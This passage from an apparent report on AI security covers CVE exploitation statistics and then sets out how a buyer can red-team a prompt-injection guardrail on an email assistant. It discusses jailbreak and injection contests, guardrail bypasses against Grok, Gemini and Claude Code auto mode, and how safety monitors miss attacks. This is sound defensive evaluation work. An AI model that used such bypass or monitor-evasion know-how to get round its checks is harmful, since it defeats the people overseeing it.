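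Those who publicise attacks often gain from alarm. Aim, Varonis and Adversa all sell protection for AI systems, and Adversa ends its article by recommending a platform that it says stops the attack. This doesn't make their demonstrations false, and Microsoft confirmed the flaws in its products by fixing them. The greater bias comes from what goes unpublished. Aim's researchers spent about three months analysing Copilot before they had a result to announce. Teams that find nothing after such an effort seldom write about it, so published successes can't be used to calculate a success rate. Developers have an interest in playing down attacks, so Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak deserves the same caution as Aim's warnings.

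Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write and classify its entries. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says the flaw directly caused harm through data theft, but The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed it before anyone exploited it. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) links the Grok leak to the theft of passwords, which Adversa never claimed to have taken. A count of harmful incidents that included these entries would be counting researchers' demonstrations.

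Severity labels describe what an attack could do, so they don't show whether anyone has exploited a weakness. Microsoft marked SearchLeak as critical, yet The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US vulnerability database.

Bypasses also tend not to get a CVE number, and the Grok leak had none when it became public. Adversa used a similar method to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, but didn't report it to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the attack worked much less often, and Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed a filter or the model. A company that relied on CVE alerts would not have heard about the attack or the improvement. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities includes only flaws with a CVE number, so a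 bypass like these could be missing from it even after a confirmed theft.

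## Vulnerability records: how many known flaws are exploited, and how soon

Most ordinary software flaws get a CVE number, and several organisations keep lists of the ones attackers have used. These records make it possible to check the saying that attackers eventually exploit every vulnerability, which can mean at least three different things:

- Attackers will sooner or later exploit every flaw that anyone discovers.
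- If attackers can reach a widely used product over the internet and attack code for one of its flaws is public, they will soon exploit that flaw.
- Attackers exploit flaws that nobody tested for more often than flaws that testers looked for.

The records are strong evidence against the claim about every flaw, and they largely support the claim about exposed products. The claim about testing is harder to check because nobody can count undiscovered flaws.

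### How many known flaws attackers use

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that over 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The figure comes from VulnCheck, which says AI helped find most of them.

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts flaws that attackers have exploited in the wild, meaning in real attacks and not just in researchers' demonstrations. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those six months.

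The 1.4% isn't the share of new flaws that attackers exploited, because many of the 495 flaws were older. In 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list, equal to at most 2.2% of the 40,000 or more CVEs published that year. But only 422 of the 884 were published in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, so attackers had exploited about 1% of the year's new flaws by the end of December.

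The ratio has also fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, though attackers have not become less active. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, deliberately does not publish a ratio of the two. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws without giving attackers anything new to exploit.

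Microsoft's monthly updates show the same gap. Its September release covered 975 flaws and its October release 1,415, compared with about 100 a month before June (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). The exploitation counts date from around the time of release, so they leave out later attacks.

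The number of flaws counted as exploited varies widely by source. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) shows that CISA lists far fewer than VulnCheck. Google's threat researchers count fewer still, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026).

| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's list | January to June | 495 |
| Several lists combined by Zero Day Clock | January to August | 674 |
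| CISA's list | To 27 November | 324 |
| Google's researchers | January to August | 141 |

VulnCheck accepts evidence from many sources, 79 of which were the first to report at least one exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. Its own decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list when Garrity wrote, so a flaw's absence from that list is weak evidence that nobody is attacking it.

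Earlier estimates were higher. In 2020, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues found that attackers had exploited about 5.5% of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018. In 2024, the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, put the share for all published CVEs at about 6%. Both groups have worked on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given CVE within 30 days.

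These estimates cover many years of attacks, while a flaw from 2026 has had only a few months to attract any. They also rely largely on sensors that detect attempted attacks, and an attempt counts even if the target wasn't vulnerable. And they predate the recent surge in CVEs. So the drop from 6% to 1.4% doesn't show that attackers are now ignoring flaws they would once have used.

All of these figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share is higher. But if attackers had exploited every flaw, as claimed, and the list contained only 1.4% of them, about 70 would have gone unnoticed for each one on the list.

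### What "eventually" assumes

Someone who believes the saying can reply that the other flaws just need more time. Suppose attackers start exploiting a given flaw at a constant rate h, measured per year. In a very short time dt, the chance that they start is h × dt, and the chance that they don't is 1 − h × dt. Multiplying the chances for all the short intervals up to time t gives e^(−ht), the chance that nobody has exploited the flaw yet. The chance that somebody has is therefore:

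1 − e^(−ht)

If h is above zero, this probability approaches 100% over time, but it can take very long. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws in the first year, h is about 0.0141, and the probability takes 49 years to reach 50% and 327 years to reach 99%, by which time few companies will still be running the same software.

The formula also assumes that every flaw has the same chance of being exploited and that this chance never changes. If attackers instead exploit the 2% of flaws they find attractive at a rate of 1.2 per year, and never exploit the other 98%, the results are the same for the first year but differ soon after.

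| Years since publication | Exploited, if every flaw has the same constant rate | Exploited, if only 2% of flaws attract attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 2% |
| 50 | 51% | 2% |

A rate that falls as companies install fixes has a similar effect. If h were 1.4% in the first year and halved every year after that, attackers would never exploit more than about 2.8% of the flaws.

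VulnCheck's figures for 2025 suggest that the rate at which attackers start exploiting flaws falls as the flaws age. About 462 of the 884 newly exploited flaws had CVE numbers from earlier years, out of well over 200,000 such entries in the catalogue. At the 1% rate seen for new flaws, attackers would have started exploiting at least 2,000 of the older ones. The comparison is rough because the number of sensors and reporters changes from year to year, but assuming a constant rate seems to overestimate the count by a factor of four or more.

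Old flaws can remain dangerous once attackers start exploiting them. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), based on attacks on servers running the company's free security software, includes flaws from 2002, 2012 and 2013 among the 50 most exploited. Attackers were still using more than 88,000 internet addresses to look for a flaw from 2017. This is good evidence that attackers keep using methods that work, but it doesn't show that they eventually exploit flaws they ignored at first.

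### How soon attacks begin

When attackers do exploit a flaw, they often do so quickly. The four measurements below cover different sets of flaws. The CrowdStrike figure comes from *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026), and the figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

| Source | Exploited flaws covered | Delay |
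|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495 newly listed in the first half of 2026 | 23% exploited on or before the day of publication; median of 80 days to listing |
| CrowdSec | 332 in internet-facing products, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
| CrowdStrike | Those with public attack code | 91% within 48 hours |
| Mandiant | Those in its 2025 data | Mean of −7 days, measured from the release of a fix |

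Mandiant's negative number means attacks began, on average, a week before the fix. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But a few flaws that attackers used long before anyone else knew about them can lower the mean a lot. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, although a company that installed every fix within four days would have avoided nine of the ten. A buyer would learn more from the median or the share of flaws exploited before a fix.

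VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may be working faster, but the median could also fall without any change in their speed, because with so many new CVEs, more of the flaws they pick will be recent. Two other figures point away from a general acceleration. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

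All four measurements cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they can't show how likely a new flaw is to be exploited. Suppose 1,000 flaws have public attack code, and attackers exploit 40 of them, 36 within two days. A report could correctly state that 90% of the exploited flaws were attacked within two days, even though that is only 3.6% of the 1,000 flaws.

That example is close to the real figures. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 pieces of attack code for 10,480 of the flaws from 2025. Even if these included all 422 flaws that attackers exploited that year, only 4% of the flaws with attack code would have been exploited. Much of the code doesn't work, though, so the share would be higher among flaws with working code. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws, and that VulnCheck's team most often rejects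 a submission because it contains no attack code.

Attackers can exploit a flaw without public exploit code. About a third of the flaws that ransomware gangs used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Groups that write their own exploits have good reason to keep them private.

### Exposure makes a large difference

CrowdSec's figures come closest to testing the claim about exposed, widely used products. CrowdSec tracks flaws that attackers can reach on internet-connected servers, so it leaves out flaws in desktop programs such as Photoshop. Of the new flaws it tracked in the second quarter of 2026, attackers exploited 67% within 90 days, compared with 8% in late 2024.

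The 67% can't replace the 1.4%, because CrowdSec chooses which flaws to track and the quarter's result involves only 42 CVEs. The company may also have become better at picking flaws that attackers will want, and its network grew during the period. Either change would raise the share even if attackers behaved the same. Still, the difference is so large that exposure must explain an important part of it. This explanation also fits Garrity's finding that a third of the flaws newly exploited in early 2026 were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites. Most of these were in WordPress add-ons, which a script can find and attack in bulk.

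CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, from 444,948 internet addresses over about nine months, with a daily peak of 10,674 eight days after publication. There were probably far fewer attackers than addresses. Four in five of the earliest addresses never appeared after the first day, and a week after disclosure about 80% of the attacking addresses belonged to large cloud providers, where anyone can rent a server briefly.

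Publishing a flaw can attract attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million Windows computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously known were attacked before disclosure. Before disclosure, a few attackers had used the flaws against selected targets, for an average of 312 days. Disclosure let many more attackers use them, and the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

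The study is old and covers only computers with one company's antivirus software, but its explanation still applies. Google's researchers think attackers now use AI mainly to study fixes and published attack code, and less to discover new flaws. Greig describes a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within a week.

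A company with an exposed, popular product should plan on having days at most to fix a flaw, and sometimes no time at all. CISA gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous exploited flaws in systems open to the internet. CrowdSec reports that attacks began within one day for more than a third of the flaws it saw exploited.

### Rediscovery and the value of testing

How many attacks testing prevents depends on rediscovery, the chance that someone else independently finds the same flaw. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws, the vendor's testers find and fix 100, and attackers would have found 20. If both groups search at random, about two of the attackers' 20 will be among the 100 fixed, so testing prevents about a tenth of the attacks. The overlap might be 15 if both groups use similar tools and look in the same places, and testing would then prevent three quarters of the attacks.

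In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* that the flaws researchers find might overlap too little with those others would find to justify the effort. Publishing a flaw that nobody else would have found mainly helps attackers, since many users are slow to install the fix. Andy Ozment replied the same year, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, that independent researchers found the same flaws fairly often. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credited more than one researcher with finding the same flaw.

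Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND examined about 200 exploits whose owners had kept the underlying flaws secret, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% a year.

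Differences in the data probably explain most of the gap. People who stockpile exploits have reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, and RAND counted a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose vendors often pay for reports of flaws, so many people were looking for the same ones. Neither study measured what defenders would most like to know, which is how often criminals rediscover a flaw.

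These results give some support to the idea that untested flaws are more dangerous. Fixing a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, and they would otherwise have found at least some of the flaws that get fixed. But the benefit comes from the fix, so a flaw that testers publish and users leave unfixed may be more dangerous than one nobody has found.

### What AI-driven discovery changes

AI could raise rediscovery rates considerably. In 2017, two researchers often used different methods on different parts of a program, while now thousands of people can run similar models over the same public code. If a defender's model can find a flaw, an attacker with a comparable model has a good chance of finding it too. Higher rediscovery rates would make testing more valuable, but would also make leaving known flaws unfixed more dangerous.

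Many flaws found by AI have not yet been fixed. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs itself, reports flaws to their maintainers, and publishes the totals for this open-source work (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
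| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws (629) therefore had a fix, and 4,458 did not. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger figure is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, although Anthropic notes that users may not have installed the fixes.

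The backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 such reports. They decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six had low severity, and they still have nine to assess. Reports like these take time that maintainers could spend fixing serious flaws.

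If all 4,458 were real and stayed open for a year, other people would find and disclose about 250 of them at RAND's rate. At the rates from Herr and colleagues, they would find between 670 and 890. Most of those people would probably be researchers, but the defender can't rely on that.

Others may already be rediscovering the flaws in the ledger, where duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely others are to find and fix them first. In an earlier post, it also noted several flaws that maintainers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. The 1,670 duplicates are 4.4% of all the findings but 23% of the 7,349 entries in the ledger, and it isn't clear which is the better basis. A jump that large could also mean that Anthropic had only just started labelling duplicates properly.

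So far, attackers don't seem to exploit AI-found flaws more often than others. Garrity counted 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, almost the same as the overall ratio. Among 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two by November, or 0.45%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 1.6%. Many of these flaws are also only months old. VulnCheck concludes that the danger from AI discovery has been overhyped, which fits the record so far but may be premature. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

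Defenders gain when maintainers fix flaws before attackers find them, and old code contains a limited number of flaws. Cisco Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through that code. Until then, fixing flaws quickly probably matters more than finding them quickly.

### Why a 1.4% rate can feel like certainty

People who work in security often find the saying true to their experience, even though attackers ignore most flaws. One reason is that they deal with many flaws at once. Suppose a company's software has 200 known flaws, and each independently has a 1.4% chance that someone, somewhere, exploits it. The chance that this happens to at least one is:

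1 − (1 − 0.014)^200 ≈ 94%

On average, attackers would exploit 2.8 of the 200. A security manager would then be right to expect attackers to use something on the list, even though any particular entry is unlikely to be exploited.

The 94% is not the chance that attackers hit this company. If each exploited flaw led to an attack on one in 100 of the companies that have it, the chance for a given flaw would be 0.014%, and for all 200 together it would be:

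1 − (1 − 0.00014)^200 ≈ 2.8%

The one-in-100 figure is invented, and the real figure varies widely. It would be much higher for a flaw like React2Shell on a public website, and close to zero for a flaw in a program that only three employees can reach. Companies also have to defend against attacks that don't use exploits. Exploits were the most common way into the networks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32% of intrusions.

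The 94% chance of at least one exploited flaw also assumes that flaws are exploited independently. Exploited flaws can come in clusters, because attackers who have learned how a product works often look for more flaws in it. In an extreme case, the 200 flaws might belong to 20 products with ten each, and attackers might exploit either all ten flaws in a product or none. If each product had a 1.4% chance of being exploited, the average would still be 2.8 exploited flaws, but the chance of at least one would drop to 25%.

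### Why these figures don't transfer to guardrail bypasses

The 1.4% can't simply be applied to guardrail bypasses. Calculating a similar percentage for them would require a count of bypasses, and public catalogues rarely include them. It's also unclear what would count as one bypass. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, one template worked with small changes in 21 scenarios. It could count as one weakness, as 21, or as one for every wording that worked.

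Trying a possible bypass also takes much less time than developing a software exploit. RAND found that developers typically needed about three weeks to turn a software flaw into a working exploit, so they had good reason to choose flaws carefully. Trying a new prompt takes seconds, and when the search program of Nasr and colleagues succeeded, it usually needed between 13 and 110 queries. An attacker therefore has much less reason to leave a possible bypass untried.

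Fixes also work differently. When a company installs the fix for an ordinary flaw, h drops to zero for that flaw on that system. For a guardrail, it makes more sense to calculate h for the whole product, by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that each one succeeds. If attackers make 500 attempts a year on the company assistant, each with a 0.2% chance of success, h is 1 and the chance of at least one success within a year is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If the vendor then blocks one successful wording and this lowers the chance per attempt to 0.19%, the yearly chance falls only to 61%.

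None of this proves that attackers exploit bypasses more often than ordinary flaws. A bypass is useful to an attacker only if the assistant can access something worth stealing or do something harmful. The number of attempts in the example is a guess. The real number isn't in the CVE record, but a company's own logs might give a minimum.

The record is directly useful for the ordinary software in an AI product. Of the 495 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, 28 were in AI systems, including gateways, agents and tools for building models. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on ten of them. A buyer can look up whether attackers have exploited a gateway's known flaws, how quickly its vendor fixed them and whether the installed version includes the fixes. The buyer should check more than one list, because VulnCheck's decoys detected attacks on two Langflow flaws that CISA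 hadn't yet listed.

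## Designing a test of an AI security product

Published scores come from other companies' systems, settings and attackers, so a buyer who wants to know whether a guardrail would protect its own assistant usually has to run its own test. The assistant that searches contracts and sends email is simple enough to illustrate the whole procedure. Before testing, the company needs written permission from everyone whose systems the test touches, including the guardrail's vendor and the mail provider. It should attack a copy of the assistant that holds made-up contracts and can email only the company's own test mailboxes, so that a successful attack sends no real data to anyone.

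### State the harm, the attacker and the budget

The goal "stop prompt injection" is too vague to test. For the email assistant, the company might name two harms: text from a contract reaches somebody who shouldn't have it, or the warehouse manager receives delivery dates that differ from the contract. Testers can check for both in the record of sent mail. The planted instructions also have to be ones that would cause harm if the assistant followed them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a jailbreak study whose highest success rate, over 80%, came from political prompts that were not clearly harmful.

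A product's score can change a lot depending on which harm is tested, so a buyer can't infer the score for one harm from the score for another. Auto mode, a safety check in Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, approves or blocks the assistant's actions for the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in one experiment and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, while no prompt injection succeeded in a third test.

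The most likely attacker here is a dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox. They can plant text in a contract, read the guardrail's documentation and practise on a copy they have bought, but they can't read the assistant's replies. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which attackers had roughly this much information about a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants knew which defences they faced and how they worked, but not the assistant's exact instructions or the name of its email tool. They didn't see its replies, but they learned which steps of each attack had worked.

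OWASP AI Exchange suggests that testers keep trying attacks for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. For the email assistant, that might mean 500 attempts per scenario by a program using a current AI model, followed by a week's work from two skilled people. Before the test begins, the company should write down how much testing it will do and what result it would accept, because stopping early is tempting when a favoured product is doing well.

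### Measure the assistant without the guardrail

If testers first attack the assistant without its guardrail, they can see how much the guardrail adds and whether the attacks are effective. The test in which no injection beat auto mode shows why this matters. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But with the check off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The check had almost nothing to stop, so the result is mainly evidence of how well the models resist injections on their own.

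The same attacks revealed more about OpenAI's equivalent check. They succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with the check on, so the check prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The company should run the baseline more than once. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of how defences affect ordinary performance, found that the accuracy of an assistant with no defence varied by up to three percentage points between identical runs. A small difference between results with and without a defence could therefore easily be chance.

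### Fix the false positive rate on real traffic

The company next decides how many false alarms it can live with. Suppose the assistant handles 400 tasks a day and the guardrail makes ten checks on each. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless checks, independently of one another, the share of tasks it interrupts is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

That is about 38 tasks a day. If the company will accept eight a day, or 2% of all tasks, the product needs a false positive rate of about 0.2% per check.

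The harmless material should come from the assistant's own work, such as a few weeks of contract searches and outgoing emails that staff have checked for attacks. Once the testers find a threshold that meets the target, they keep it fixed for the rest of the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept each classifier's false positive rate below 5%, using an existing test set and 300 synthetic emails. This was reasonable for a contest, but at ten checks per task, a rate of 5% would interrupt 40% of the email assistant's tasks.

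### Replay known attacks, then adapt them

The testers start with known attacks because these take little effort to try. They rewrite the attacks to suit the assistant, for example by asking it to forward a contract. They also add some undisguised requests, since Cisco Talos found attackers succeeding with little more than a false claim of permission. They upload the altered contracts the way a supplier's documents normally arrive, because pasting the text straight into the model's input could skip a filter that works on uploads or miss a fault in the search.

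Testers also have to confirm that the assistant opened the contract. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which tests agents on the web, treats a run as inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no warning about it. If the assistant opened the altered contract in 40 of 100 runs and the attack worked in four, the attack's success rate is 10% (four of 40). Reporting 4% would make the product look more secure than the test showed.

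A program then revises the attacks, using the results of earlier attempts against the complete system. Skilled people attack last because their time is the most expensive and they can start from what the program found. The table shows invented results for 60 scenarios. The counts are cumulative, and the attackers adapt separately to the assistant with the guardrail and the assistant without it.

| Stage | Scenarios broken without the guardrail | Scenarios broken with it |
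|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, one attempt each | 15 | 2 |
| Adaptive program, up to 500 attempts each | 45 | 18 |
| Skilled people | 51 | 27 |

The guardrail reduces successful attacks by 87% when the attacks are already known, but by only 47% by the end of the test. A company worried about bored employees could reasonably buy it based on the first row, but a company worried about industrial spies should use the last row.

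It also helps to record how many attempts attackers needed. In the hardest search setting of LLMail-Inject, with the model GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, 32% beat an LLM judge and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across the contest's main phase, successful teams made an average of 89 failed attempts before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge. The counts varied very widely between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded, but a test that stopped after 100 attempts would have missed some of the judge's failures.

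### Judge success by what the whole system did

Counting the attacks that get past the guardrail can be misleading. In the main phase of LLMail-Inject, about 180,000 of 371,000 submissions went undetected, but only about 3,000 of these made the assistant send the right message to the right address. A larger share of the attacks that the defences caught, 21,400 of 183,000, would have achieved their goal if nothing had blocked them. Participants who disguised an attack well enough to escape detection often made it too obscure for the assistant to follow.

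For the email assistant, testers can decide most cases from the mail server's log, which records the recipient and the text. They can't rely on the assistant's own account, because a model may report sending an email without having called the tool. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) counts such reports separately and takes losses from system logs. It also records the size of each loss, because a pass-or-fail result treats a loss of 50 yuan the same as one of 40,000. Similarly, a leaked delivery address and a leaked price list shouldn't count equally.

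Testing the whole system can also reveal actions that the product never inspects. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, particularly because file edits did not go through the check.

Some outcomes need judgement, such as whether a summary misleads the warehouse manager. An automated grader can sort these cases, but Nasr and colleagues found such graders unreliable, so people should check every reported success and a random sample of reported failures. Asking the same grader again is a poor substitute for human review. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings on its main benchmark, because the model tended to repeat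 its mistakes. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked by hand 200 of the labels an LLM had given to contest entries and agreed with 198.

### Fix, retest and repeat after every update

When an attack works, the vendor or the company can change the product, but retesting with the same attack shows only that this wording no longer works. The testers should therefore keep some successful attacks secret for the retest. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this with auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the check after seeing some of Apollo's attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all these attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Retesting only the attacks that the old version had missed would not have revealed the new misses.

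Retests need new attacks too. Abdelnabi and colleagues improved their defences and reopened the contest, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by all the defences combined. The attackers had also improved. A text classifier from the first phase caught 60% of that phase's working attacks but only 42% of the second phase's. Because several defences changed at once, the contest can't show which change helped most. A company can find out by changing one defence at a time.

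The company should rerun the harmless traffic and known attacks after every update to the guardrail, the model or the assistant's tools, and rerun the full test after a major update. Products change quickly enough to make this retesting burdensome. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its check.

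*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite test, however well scheduled, can't rule out an attacker who behaves normally until the test ends. A supplier could send clean contracts throughout the trial month and plant the first instruction the month after. In Singh's experiments with a simulated banking assistant, a continuous monitor that could permanently withdraw approval reduced security violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, although the assistant also carried out fewer tasks. For the email assistant, somebody therefore has to keep reading the mail log after the purchase.

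### What zero successes prove

The repeated-attempts formula also works in reverse. After n independent attempts with no success, the upper 95% limit on the success rate p is the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives exact figures: 29 clean trials bring the limit below 10%, 299 bring it below 1%, and 2,995 bring it below 0.1%. By the same rule, the company needs about 1,500 independent harmless checks without an alarm to show that the guardrail meets the target of 0.2% false alarms per check.

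The hard part is deciding what to count as n. If all 720 runs in the Claude Code test were independent, the limit would be 3/720, or 0.4%. But the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and a scenario that fails once will probably fail again. If repeat runs of a scenario give no new information, n is 72 and the limit is 3/72, or 4.2%. The second figure is safer to quote. It is an upper limit on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would succeed.

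The truth may lie in between. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rough correction for related runs:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming benchmark. Correlations in attack tests may differ, but the table shows what those values would mean for 720 runs.

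| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective number of trials | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.59 | 114 | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 75 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Running each scenario 100 times instead of ten would hardly improve the last two rows. Writing more scenarios would.

All these limits assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result on one population of attacks places no limit on the success rate in a different population. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than on the models in the test.

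On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its figure of zero, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, designed the attack. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three of five for two versions of the attack and four of five for a third. These results are ample evidence that the attack can work, but with three successes in five the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so they are no guide to how often it would work elsewhere.

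The two results are compatible, because one is an average over 72 scenarios chosen in advance and the other is the success rate of a single attack built for the target. The attack was also of a different kind: Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction. Even the cautious limit of 4.2% therefore didn't apply to it. Crosley reports that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability, on the grounds that auto mode is a best-effort check and that isolating the assistant is the real protection. That position is sensible, but much more modest than what a reader would infer from a headline figure of zero.

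### Results to ask a vendor for

A buyer can ask for most of the same evidence before paying for a test. The list below draws on Kaur's reporting template, Zeltser's questions for vendors and a VentureBeat article, *Researchers broke every AI defense they tested*.

- The number of separate scenarios, runs per scenario and harmful outcomes, with an upper limit wherever the result is zero.
- The same figures for the same model without the product.
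- The false positive rate at exactly the settings used for the attacks, and a description of the harmless material.
- The success rate against attackers who adapted to this product, along with their attempts, time, tools and knowledge of the design.
- Separate results for typed attacks, planted attacks, attacks spread over a long conversation and harmful tool calls, including a list of what nobody tested.
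- The version and date of the test, who paid for it and whether the vendor saw the attacks beforehand.
- How long the vendor took to fix the last few bypasses, and how the fixed version did against attacks it hadn't seen.
- What the assistant does if the guardrail's service goes down, since it might stop working or carry on unprotected.

Counts matter more than percentages, and a laboratory score that gives credit for logging can't replace those counts. Many vendors will struggle to provide all this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. A vendor that admits a gap is still easier to deal with than one that gives 99% as the answer to every question.

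### Cost, realism and the spread of attack knowledge

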